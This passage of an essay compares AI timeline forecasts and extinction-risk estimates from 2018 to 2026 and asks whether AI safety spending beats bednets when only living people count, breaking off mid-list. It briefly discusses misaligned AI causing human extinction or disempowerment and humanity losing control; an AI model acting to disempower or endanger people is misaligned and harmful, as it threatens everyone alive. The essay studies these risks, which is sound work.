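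They look for such options among actions that affect which persistent state, or lasting condition, the world enters. Suppose there are two such states, one much better than the other, and the world is in neither but may soon settle into one. If someone can now make the better one more likely, the effect of her action will last as long as the state does. She needs to know which state is better and how to make it more likely, but she doesn't have to predict what people will want in the year 9000 or how they will live.

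Extinction is the clearest example of a persistent state, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill also count humanity's survival as a persistent state, because they expect it to last a very long time despite the risks. They add that a world ruled by a superintelligent AI could be another, even if its population were large. AI fits the argument well because it may soon determine which of several persistent states the world enters, and the shorter the timeline, the sooner this would happen.

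If survival did not persist, the difference made by preventing extinction would wash out like any other effect, as it does in the constant-risk model. Suppose someone prevents an extinction in 2035 and the risk afterwards is one in six a century. A thousand years later there is only a 16% chance that anyone is left, so the expected effect of preventing the extinction falls to 16% of its original size. After 2,500 years it is down to about 1%. With a risk of 0.01% a century, it would still be above 99% at that point.

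Humanity's past record gives only limited help in choosing between these figures. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate, based on the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has already survived, that humanity could expect to last at least 87,000 more years if it faced only natural dangers. That corresponds to an extinction risk of roughly 0.1% a century at most. The estimate doesn't cover misaligned AI or engineered viruses, which did not exist for almost all of that time and which account for most of Ord's one in six.

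The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Tarsney's paper explains that he calls the events that cut such effects short "exogenous nullifying events". One kind puts the world in the bad state later, as when humanity survives a pandemic in 2035 but dies out in a war in 2600. The other kind would have produced the good state even without the intervention. The more frequent these events are, the sooner the benefit of preventing the pandemic disappears.

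Some writers use "washing out" differently. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad uses it to mean that possible good and bad effects cancel. His example is Rome's destruction of Carthage, which clearly changed the course of Western history. Nobody at the time could have known whether the change would be for better or worse, and it is hard to say even now. Persistent states don't solve this problem, because knowing that a result will last doesn't help someone who can't tell whether it will be good or bad.

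The problem can also arise for safety work. Thorstad notes that Ord and others oppose research on deflecting asteroids because mining companies or armies could use the technique and might send an asteroid towards the Earth. Greaves and MacAskill reply that, for AI safety, it would be "overly pessimistic" to think the work no more likely to succeed than to make things worse. They offer no evidence for this judgement about a young field beyond the work's intended purpose.

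In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that nobody is justified in believing that anything people can do now will have a non-negligible good effect more than a billion years ahead, and that expectations about such distant effects should play no part in decisions. If he is right, the calculation should leave out the scenarios in which humanity fills the galaxy for trillions of years. But the restricted estimate covers only a million years, so his argument doesn't affect it, and more than 99.9% of that estimate comes after *t* whether *t* is 100 years or just under 1,000.

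## 2020 to 2026: forecasts place transformative AI inside the first hundred years

A widely quoted 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill suggested a threshold of 100 years for the long-term future, which is more than three times as long as the 31 years then left until 2052. Scott Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, used Cotra's figures to argue that AI safety doesn't need an appeal to the distant future. He told readers under about 50, who would be under about 80 in 2052, that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know".

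### Three claims about this century

According to *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's report, Open Philanthropy wanted to know when human-level AI would arrive because it was spending money on AI safety. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a transformative system, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it. She based the first estimate on quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, or the much larger amount that evolution needed to produce that brain. She divided her probability among several such anchors and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

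Cotra's definition of transformative AI was demanding. The system had to be able to raise world economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. At that rate the economy doubles in four years or less. Her dates were provisional, and in *Draft report on AI timelines* she warned that her numbers were "very much in flux".

Ord's *The precipice*, also from 2020, estimates the risk from AI but does not forecast when transformative AI will arrive. He put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten, the largest item in his total of one in six. This is his own judgement after reviewing the arguments, and he says that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. His period is the same length as the 2021 threshold, so his one in ten covers only catastrophes that begin in the near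 future.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2021 series on his blog, Cold Takes, that the 21st century could be the most important in human history. Drawing on Cotra's report, expert surveys and other people's work on economic growth, he estimated a chance of more than 10% for transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he calls Cotra's method the best available for making a best guess, but accepts that it lacks the track record of something like climate modelling.

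### The dates in late 2026

The fastest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Brendan Halstead gave January 2029 and Eli Lifland January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

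All those dates are for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. On 10 November 2026 the group turned to a harder milestone, the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

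Their main new evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although they want a pause.

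Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that people are starting to treat a possibility as the baseline. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI, and finds that it handles much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicts. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders overestimated it only slightly.

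The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much later date, from a panel surveyed in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

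People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Multiplying by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the year by which AGI is more likely than not falls in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.)

The same panel also answered a question closer to the original meaning of transformative AI. On average, the experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI will be comparable to a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these add up to about a one in three chance of change at least as large as the agricultural revolution within 14 years, even though the panel's median date for AGI is much later.

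Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It published the latest round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, respondents gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. The term means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave the same chance that every occupation could be automated by 2098.

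Those two milestones sound almost the same, but their dates are 56 years apart, and the survey's organisers say they don't know why. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

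Other polls use easier definitions. The forecasting website Metaculus has separate questions for "weakly general" AI and for a fuller kind that must also control a robot, and its users expect both well before the end of the century. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. With so few respondents, the poll mostly shows how much the answer depends on the definition.

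### Do they all fall before the line?

The hundred years start on the date of the decision, so a forecast from 2020 must put transformative AI before 2120 to fall inside them, and one from 2026 must put it before 2126. The table applies this threshold to each central estimate.

| Forecast | Milestone | 50% date | Line | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | transformative AI | 2052 | 2120 | 68 years |
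| Karnofsky, 2021 | transformative AI | about 2060 | 2121 | 61 years |
| AI Impacts, 2022 round | all occupations automatable | 2164 | 2122 | 42 years too late |
| AI Impacts, 2023 round | all occupations automatable | 2116 | 2123 | 7 years |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | all occupations automatable | 2098 | 2124 | 26 years |
| AI Impacts, 2024 round | high-level machine intelligence | 2042 | 2124 | 82 years |
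| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AGI | late 2050s | 2126 | nearly 70 years |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2126 | 99 years |

Every current central estimate, including the slow ones, places transformative AI within the first hundred years. But as recently as 2022, researchers answering the question about occupations gave a date well beyond that. So when Alexander was writing, whether experts placed AI in the near future depended on how they were asked.

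No single forecast falls entirely within the first hundred years either. The panel gives about a 20% chance that AGI will arrive in 2100 or later, or never, and its published figures don't show how much of that falls between 2100 and 2126. Even forecasters with short timelines have allowed for much later dates. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2195, and Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after 2165. Someone who accepts these forecasts can say that transformative AI will probably, but not certainly, arrive within a hundred years. This uncertainty matters little with a threshold of 1,000 years, since even 2164 falls more than eight centuries before it.

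### How many living people would be there

An event within the first hundred years can still come too late to affect most people now alive. Population projections show how quickly their number will fall. Everyone aged 10 or over in 2036, 25 or over in 2051, or 50 or over in 2076 is already alive in 2026. Dividing the projected size of each age group by today's population of 8.3 billion gives the share of people now alive who will still be living in that year. The figures below are rough and based on the medium projection in the United Nations' *World Population Prospects* (2024).

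| Year | World population | Born since 2026 | Also alive in 2026 | Share of the 2026 population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 7.6 billion | 92% |
| 2051 | 9.7 billion | 3.2 billion | 6.5 billion | 78% |
| 2076 | 10.3 billion | 6.2 billion | 4.1 billion | 49% |

By 2098 the share would be roughly one in five. A woman who is 30 in 2026 will be 46 if machines can do every task by 2042, but she would have to live to 102 to see every occupation become automatable if that happens only in 2098. Both dates come from the same researchers in one survey, and both fall within the first hundred years.

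If everyone died in 2076, all 10.3 billion deaths would be near-future harms for someone deciding in 2026, but 6.2 billion of the dead would be people who do not exist yet. A justification based only on people alive today leaves out those 6.2 billion. It also includes a smaller loss for each of the other 4.1 billion, who would all be 50 or older and would lose fewer years of life than if the disaster had come in 2036.

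In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, argued that more precise dates would change little in practice. He says most useful work, such as better risk assessment and basic safety research, is worth doing across any reasonable range of timelines, though the difference between one year and a hundred would matter. He may be right about what to do, but the date still greatly affects how much today's population stands to gain, because almost half as many people now alive could benefit if transformative AI arrives in 2076 rather than 2036.

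### How likely a catastrophe is

None of the dates so far gives the chance of a catastrophe. Mowshowitz distinguishes several timelines that people confuse, including the time until an AI has a given ability, until people can no longer change the outcome, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. After METR's report, Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee pointed out in reply that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence.

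In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", compared with 5% in the 2023 round. The mean was 18.3%. The question sets no deadline. It also combines extinction with disempowerment, which might kill nobody, and that difference matters greatly for a case based on the lives of people alive today.

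Estimates of existential risk from AI vary far more than the forecast dates do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that researchers' estimates in the 2023 round ran from 0% to 100%. It also reports that 241 language models, asked the same question, agreed on a figure near the researchers', but this is not independent evidence because the models learned from what people have written. Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the question before the event began. These people had chosen to attend, so they were hardly typical.

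Current and former employees of AI companies give high figures, though for different events. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports three of them. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare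 är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some thought the risk low, others thought too little was known to give a figure, and three mathematics professors put it at 60–80%.

The word "catastrophic" can mislead. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a severe financial fraud could qualify without killing anyone.

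Forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive can be checked along the way. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success, and in May METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasts of extinction have no comparable check. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasters who said it was unlikely.

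Given the panel's dates, an assumed 10% chance of extinction soon after AGI arrives implies about a 4% chance of extinction by 2050 and 8% by 2100. Assuming 1% instead implies 0.4% and 0.8%. Whether 0.4% is enough to justify safety work for the sake of living people depends on what the work costs and achieves, and on how much one discounts later benefits.

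## 2018 to 2022: the case for AI safety that counts only living people

In 2018, the usual argument for reducing existential risk was that a vast number of people could live in the future if humanity survived. Someone who gave no weight to people who do not yet exist could easily conclude that the work had little value. Gregory Lewis's *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (2018) pointed out that extinction would also kill everyone now alive. Lewis estimated the cost of saving them and said he knew of nobody who had done so before.

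### The cost of a year of life

Lewis started from a world population of 7.6 billion, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, the average person would lose 32.5 years, and humanity would lose 247 billion years of life. He assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century, spread evenly, or one in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion in a given year would cut that year's risk by a hundredth, a rate he took from a paper on pandemics by Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

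On these figures, $1 billion has a one in a million chance of preventing extinction and saves 247,000 years of life in expectation, at about $4,000 per year of life. Because all the inputs are uncertain, Lewis used ranges instead of single numbers. His model gave about 330,000 years of life for the $1 billion, at a cost of $1,500 to $26,000 per year of life, with a mean of $9,200.

That mean is three times the figure of about $3,000 per year of life that comes from dividing $1 billion by 330,000 years. This is probably because averaging costs gives great weight to cases in which the money achieves almost nothing and each year of life costs an enormous amount. A donor who wants to save as many years as possible in expectation should use the lower figure. Lewis also warned that choosing a different statistical distribution could change his results by a factor of about two.

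He judged that reducing existential risk was a good buy compared with what rich countries pay for extra health care, but a poor one compared with the best health charities in poor countries. This did not surprise him. He coined the phrase "surprising and suspicious convergence", which Greaves and MacAskill apply to bednets, and he would have been just as suspicious if existential risk work had come out best for people alive today. But he noted that even "good but not the best" is useful to anyone unsure whether future people count, because the work then has some value on both views.

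Lewis based his estimate on a single year because the value of the work changes over time for someone who counts only people alive now. If a donor waits until 2028 to spend the $1 billion, some of the people alive in 2018 will have died, and the people born since will not count. Other person-affecting views count everyone who will exist whatever we do. On those views, someone who plants a bomb with a thousand-year timer harms its victims, although none of them has been born. A disaster a century from now would also kill people who count, and only the births it prevented would be left out. So the date of a catastrophe matters most to strict presentists, who count only people alive now and have the least reason to work on distant dangers.

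### Leaving out the moral philosophy

Lewis's estimate covered extinction from any cause. In February 2022, Neel Nanda, who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic, made a similar argument about AI and pandemics. In *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, he advised people who introduce newcomers to effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, to drop most of the discussion of future generations. He thought they should defend two claims instead, that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime and that pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. He argued that either claim is enough to justify a career spent on the problem.

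For AI, Nanda argued that evolution produced human intelligence under severe constraints, such as the energy a brain uses and the width of the birth canal. Engineers don't face those constraints, so they may well build something more intelligent than people. Gorillas survive today mainly because humans want them to, and people could end up in a similar position. He put the chance of extinction from AI at probably 10–20%, with a lot of uncertainty, but he wanted an argument that would still hold if the chance were 1%.

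Nanda himself worked full-time on AI safety, though he doubted total utilitarianism and cared more about people alive now than about people in the distant future. He said these disagreements with other effective altruists made almost no difference to what he did.

A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million deaths in expectation. GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar, says malaria kills around 600,000 people a year. At that rate, 80 million deaths is more than 130 years of malaria deaths. But a large danger is a good reason to choose a career only if the career can reduce it. Nanda says reducing the danger is feasible but doesn't estimate what a given amount of work or money would achieve.

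Scott Alexander came closer to such an estimate in April 2022. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, he calculated that a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of an apocalypse is worth 7,000 lives, a millionth of seven billion. The charities GiveWell recommends would need about $30 million to save that many people. Someone who counted only living people should therefore prefer those charities if spending $30 million on preventing extinction cut the risk by less than one in a million. Alexander doubted that the choice would ever arise in this form, writing that nobody can calculate such small probabilities reliably and that $30 million would probably cut the risk by much more.

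Alexander constructed one case in which the two outlooks disagree. A donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or prevent a nuclear war that has a 1% chance of killing all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who ignores future generations, but a longtermist would choose to prevent the war. Alexander pointed out that nobody gets the chance to end a billion people's poverty with certainty, and that he had included that option only to make the numbers equal.

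The journalist Matthew Yglesias reached a similar conclusion later that year in *What's long-term about “longtermism”?*, published in his newsletter, Slow Boring. He wrote that the people who worry about AI believe current research could well lead to human extinction within 20 to 40 years. That belief is very controversial, but it isn't controversial to add that we should try to prevent extinction. He compared their position to that of a charity worker who, while handing out bednets, discovers a new malaria parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within decades. She would have to persuade people that the parasite was real, but they wouldn't need to share the moral outlook that took her to the region.

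Yglesias is right that, on almost every moral view, people should stop a *probable* extinction. The example is less helpful if the parasite has only a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and nobody knows whether a billion dollars would make any difference. Then it matters how many people would benefit and whether the same money would do more good elsewhere.

### The chance of catastrophe at which AI safety beats bednets

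Greaves and MacAskill published the figures needed for this comparison in 2021, although they used them to make a case about the far future. They assumed at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the coming century. They also estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would reduce that chance by at least 1% of its value, or at least one in 100,000 in absolute terms.

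If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, $1 billion spent on AI safety saves 80,000 of them in expectation, at $12,500 each. Bednets save a life for $4,000 on Greaves and MacAskill's figure, so they are about three times as cost-effective. But the 0.1% chance of catastrophe used here is deliberately cautious, and the expert judgements Greaves and MacAskill cite are between 1% and 10%. At 1%, saving a life through AI safety costs $1,250, and at 10% it costs $125. AI safety and bednets cost the same per life saved if the chance of catastrophe is about 0.3%.

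The comparison is very different for someone who also counts future people. At the cautious 0.1% chance of catastrophe, $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 of a living person, against 0.025 for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that the same $100 is worth 100 lives on their restricted estimate of the future, a million on their low estimate and a trillion on their main one. Even on the restricted estimate, a longtermist could overestimate what safety work achieves by a factor of a thousand and still prefer it to bednets. A donor who counts only living people would prefer bednets at 0.1%. At a 1% chance of catastrophe she would prefer safety work even if she had overestimated its effect by a factor of about 3, and at 10% by a factor of about 30.

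The bednet figure is much better supported than the AI figure. GiveWell (2021) worked through a grant in Guinea for which the average cost was about $4,500 a life:

1. At about $4.50 each, $4,500 buys and delivers about 1,000 nets, of which people actually use about 795.
2. Each net in use covers 1.8 people on average, so these nets protect about 1,430 people.
3. Without nets, about 12 of them would die each year from all causes. Trials of nets suggest that the number falls to about 11.4.
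4. The nets last 2.1 years on average, so they prevent about 1.3 deaths.
5. Some other funders will respond by moving their own money elsewhere, which reduces the total to one death prevented.

People can check most of these steps by counting nets or running trials. Greaves and MacAskill used only one step for AI safety, their estimate that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, and nobody can check it by either method.

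The cost of saving a life with nets has probably risen since. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023) puts it at $3,000 to $8,000 depending on the country, and about $5,000 for Uganda. Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight*, a 2026 fundraising page, uses an average of $5,000 for nets and malaria medicine together. At $5,000 a life, AI safety becomes more cost-effective than bednets when the chance of catastrophe rises above 0.25%.

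Other adjustments favour bednets. Malaria mostly kills young children, who have most of their lives ahead of them. GiveWell gives the death of a child under five a weight of 116, compared with 73 for an older person who dies of malaria. If we apply the lower weight to everyone an AI catastrophe would kill, the break-even chance rises to about 0.4%. It rises further, to about 0.5%, if the catastrophe happens in 2051, when only about 78% of the people alive in 2026 will still be living. These figures still leave out the higher incomes that children protected from malaria may earn as adults, which account for between a quarter and two-fifths of the benefits in GiveWell's model.

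Half a percent is low compared with the median AI researcher's 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey, although the survey figure also covers permanent disempowerment. Someone who accepts a figure near 10% would prefer bednets only if they thought $1 billion removes much less than 1% of that risk.

### Lifland's comparison

In August 2022, Eli Lifland, later a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, tested whether the argument for AI safety worked without counting future people. It seemed too convenient to him that people should work on the same problem whether they cared about future generations as much as their own or not at all. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (Lifland, 2022) gives rough estimates of the cost of saving one living person, or of doing an equal amount of good for animals.

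| Use of money | Cost per life or equivalent |
|---|---|
| Reducing AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 |
| Preventing extreme pandemics | $1,000 |
| Preventing nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bednets | $4,500 |

For AI, Lifland assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe this century, following Ord. He used an estimate made several years earlier by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that another $100 million a year would reduce AI risk by 1%. He assumed the spending would have to continue for 30 years, a total of $3 billion. On these assumptions, it would save eight million lives in expectation.

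In his table, AI safety saves a life for one-twelfth of what it costs global health charities, but he described the options as approximately equal because he thought each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. He concluded that caring about future people may be necessary to put existential risk far ahead of everything else, and that without counting them, the ranking depends on how effective safety work is and how much animals matter.

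Several of the figures are weak even as rough estimates. Lifland says he assumes that nuclear war is as easy to prevent as pandemics, but he uses $25 billion as the cost of removing 1% of the nuclear risk, while his figure for pandemics implies about $2.4 billion. At $2.4 billion, preventing nuclear war would cost $120 a life and rank first in the table. He also gave a range of $125 to $1,250 for existential risk work in general. A commenter on his post objected that the range came from a proposal about how much funders should be willing to pay, which doesn't show that anyone can reduce risk at that price.

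Another commenter pointed out a different problem with the animal figure. Farmed chickens live for between 40 days and two years, and a campaign for better cages usually helps birds that hatch after it succeeds. Someone who counts only individuals alive today should therefore give almost no weight to such campaigns, which are AI safety's closest rival in the table. A less strict view could include future chickens, but it would also have to include many future people, such as those who would be born under a permanent dictatorship.

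Lifland also questioned Alexander's claim that $30 million could probably do much better than a one-in-a-million cut in risk. That holds if the chance of AI catastrophe is 1% and $1 billion removes a hundredth of it, because $30 million would then buy a cut of three in a million. With Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1%, the cut would be only 0.3 in a million, and bednets would be better. Lifland also rejected the idea that such small numbers can be ignored because they are hard to calculate. One day's work by an average safety researcher must reduce the risk by less than one in a million, but the researcher still has to decide whether to do it.

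Alexander replied in the comments that ordinary people don't choose causes by comparing costs per life, and wouldn't do that arithmetic if offered a choice between stopping everyone they love from dying and giving chickens bigger cages. He also said that his own longtermism rested on the simple idea that human extinction would be "extra bad, even compared to many billions of deaths". Lifland answered that if this idea is part of why people who recruit others to AI safety work care so much about AI, they should say so, because it would be misleading to present only the deaths.

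The case for AI safety based on its benefits to people alive today still depends on concern for strangers. Alexander's warning that AI might kill "you and everyone you know" appeals to the reader's concern for herself, her family and her friends, but the cost per life counts eight billion people, most of whom she will never meet. If the chance of catastrophe is 10% and $1 billion lowers it to 9.9%, a gift of $5,000 saves 40 people in expectation but lowers the giver's own chance of dying by only one in 200 million. Lifland notes that someone who cared only about herself and her family would do better to enjoy her life.

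Yglesias had read Lifland's post and objected to ranking causes. He writes five columns a week, and thought that devoting most of them to AI would bore his readers without making anyone safer. So he writes about AI when he has something to say, and gives a tenth of his subscription income to GiveWell's fund. He could not remember anyone claiming to need another $75 million to carry out a plan that would probably prevent extinction, and thought anyone with such a plan would find the money.

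This is a good answer for a columnist, who can write about AI and still give to malaria charities. It is less helpful to a foundation that funds both causes and has to decide where its next $100 million should go. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised the amount it would give to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 from $175 million to $1 billion, and described the increase as a one-off surge. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a list of grant-makers compiled in 2026, it was also expected to give about $1 billion to AI safety that year.

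### What another billion dollars buys

Lewis assumes that removing 1% of the extinction risk over a century would take $1 billion a year, or $100 billion in total. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion is enough for AI, and Lifland assumes $3 billion. Lewis's point estimates work out to about $130,000 per life, roughly 350 times Lifland's $375. Lewis assumes a risk ten times lower and a cost of reducing it 33 times higher, which together account for almost all of the gap. Both calculations count only living people, so none of the gap comes from moral philosophy. Lewis predicted that people who found his estimate far too high or too low would mostly be disagreeing about the facts.

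The table gives the cost of saving one living person, assuming that a catastrophe would kill eight billion people. That cost depends heavily on what the money achieves.

| Chance of AI catastrophe | $1 billion removes 1% of it | 0.1% of it | 0.01% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |
| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 10% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| Chance at which it matches bednets at $5,000 | 0.25% | 2.5% | 25% |

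In each column, AI safety is as cost-effective as bednets if $1 billion lowers the chance of everyone's death by one in 40,000. For someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, that means removing one part in 4,000 of the risk. This looks like a low bar, but no one has measured how close any safety programme comes to it.

The estimate that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk was made when AI safety had few funders. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI safety as a key focus, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on it. At that rate, $1 billion would last more than 30 years. They added in a footnote that neglect was "crucial to the argument", and that they weren't sure strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term work.

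AI safety funding has grown very quickly since then. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017. The amounts in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, including $350 million from Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The 2026 figures are expected amounts, many of them guesses, and a few grants may be counted twice. They also exclude spending by governments and AI companies. At the 2026 rate, $1 billion is about seven months of philanthropic giving to AI safety.

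Another billion dollars would probably achieve less now than in 2021, because the most promising projects can now find funding elsewhere. A commenter on Lifland's post had predicted this, guessing that donors would spend at least tens of billions of dollars on existential risk over the following decades and that returns would then be 10 to 100 times lower than on the first billion. If the first billion removed 1% of the risk from AI, a billion spent then would remove 0.1% or 0.01%, and AI safety would beat bednets only if the chance of catastrophe was above 2.5% or 25%, respectively.

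The same commenter had earlier calculated a break-even point. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point for less than $234 billion would save living people more cheaply than GiveWell's best charities could. That figure implies that the charities save a life for about $3,000. At $5,000 a life and with today's population, the break-even point rises to about $415 billion. He thought $10 billion might be enough for the first percentage point, but that the next might cost more than $100 billion. At that price, AI safety would still save lives more cheaply than the charities, but only by a factor of a few, which is less than the uncertainty in the estimates.

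Lifland was not sure that returns had to fall this way. AI safety had no established methods in 2022, so there may have been few easy successes for the first donors to pay for, and he doubted whether all the earlier work had done more good than harm. Another commenter said he had worked on analyses that assumed steadily diminishing returns and found that AI safety generally saved living people more cheaply than GiveWell's charities. But those analyses covered only about the first $3 billion, most of which would be used up by philanthropic spending in 2025 and 2026 alone.

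Malaria prevention still needs more money. GiveWell recently made its largest grant ever, $276 million for about 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Even so, Giving What We Can reports that the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys nets, was about $200 million short of what it needed for distributions in 2026. A donor who leaves AI safety because of falling returns can still buy nets at roughly the usual price.

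### MacAskill's objection

MacAskill, in a long comment on Alexander's post, said that someone who cared only about the next 20 years should still want the world to do far more about global catastrophes. But he didn't think that people focused on the near term and people focused on the long term agreed on what was best to do. Even if they did, he said, their agreement would be "a very fragile state of affairs" that could change as more money went into the work or as the evidence changed.

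A hypothetical example shows how the agreement could end as spending grows. Suppose that each doubling of the total ever spent on AI safety removes the same share of the risk, and that going from $1 billion to $2 billion removes 1% of the risk. Going from $10 billion to $11 billion then removes only about 0.14%. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, a donor who counts only living people should switch to bednets when the total reaches about $5 billion, which would happen by 2028 at the 2026 rate of giving. If the chance is 10%, she should switch at about $57 billion. A donor who also counts the 100 trillion future lives of the restricted estimate should continue until the total is about $70 trillion, even if the chance is 1%. No formula is reliable over such a range, but the first donor would clearly switch long before the second.

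MacAskill's broader advice was to persuade people of a goal and not just of the best current means to it, because the best means can change. If people give up beef for the sake of their health, they may eat more chicken instead, which is no help to someone who hoped to reduce animal suffering. He gave three examples of what could go wrong if people came to AI safety only because they were afraid of dying:

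- Researchers make AI do what its users intend, and the users lock in bad values. The people who came because of the danger of extinction might have done nothing to prevent this.
- People who care only about the present learn how much AI could do for them, decide that the danger is small in comparison, and try to speed it up.
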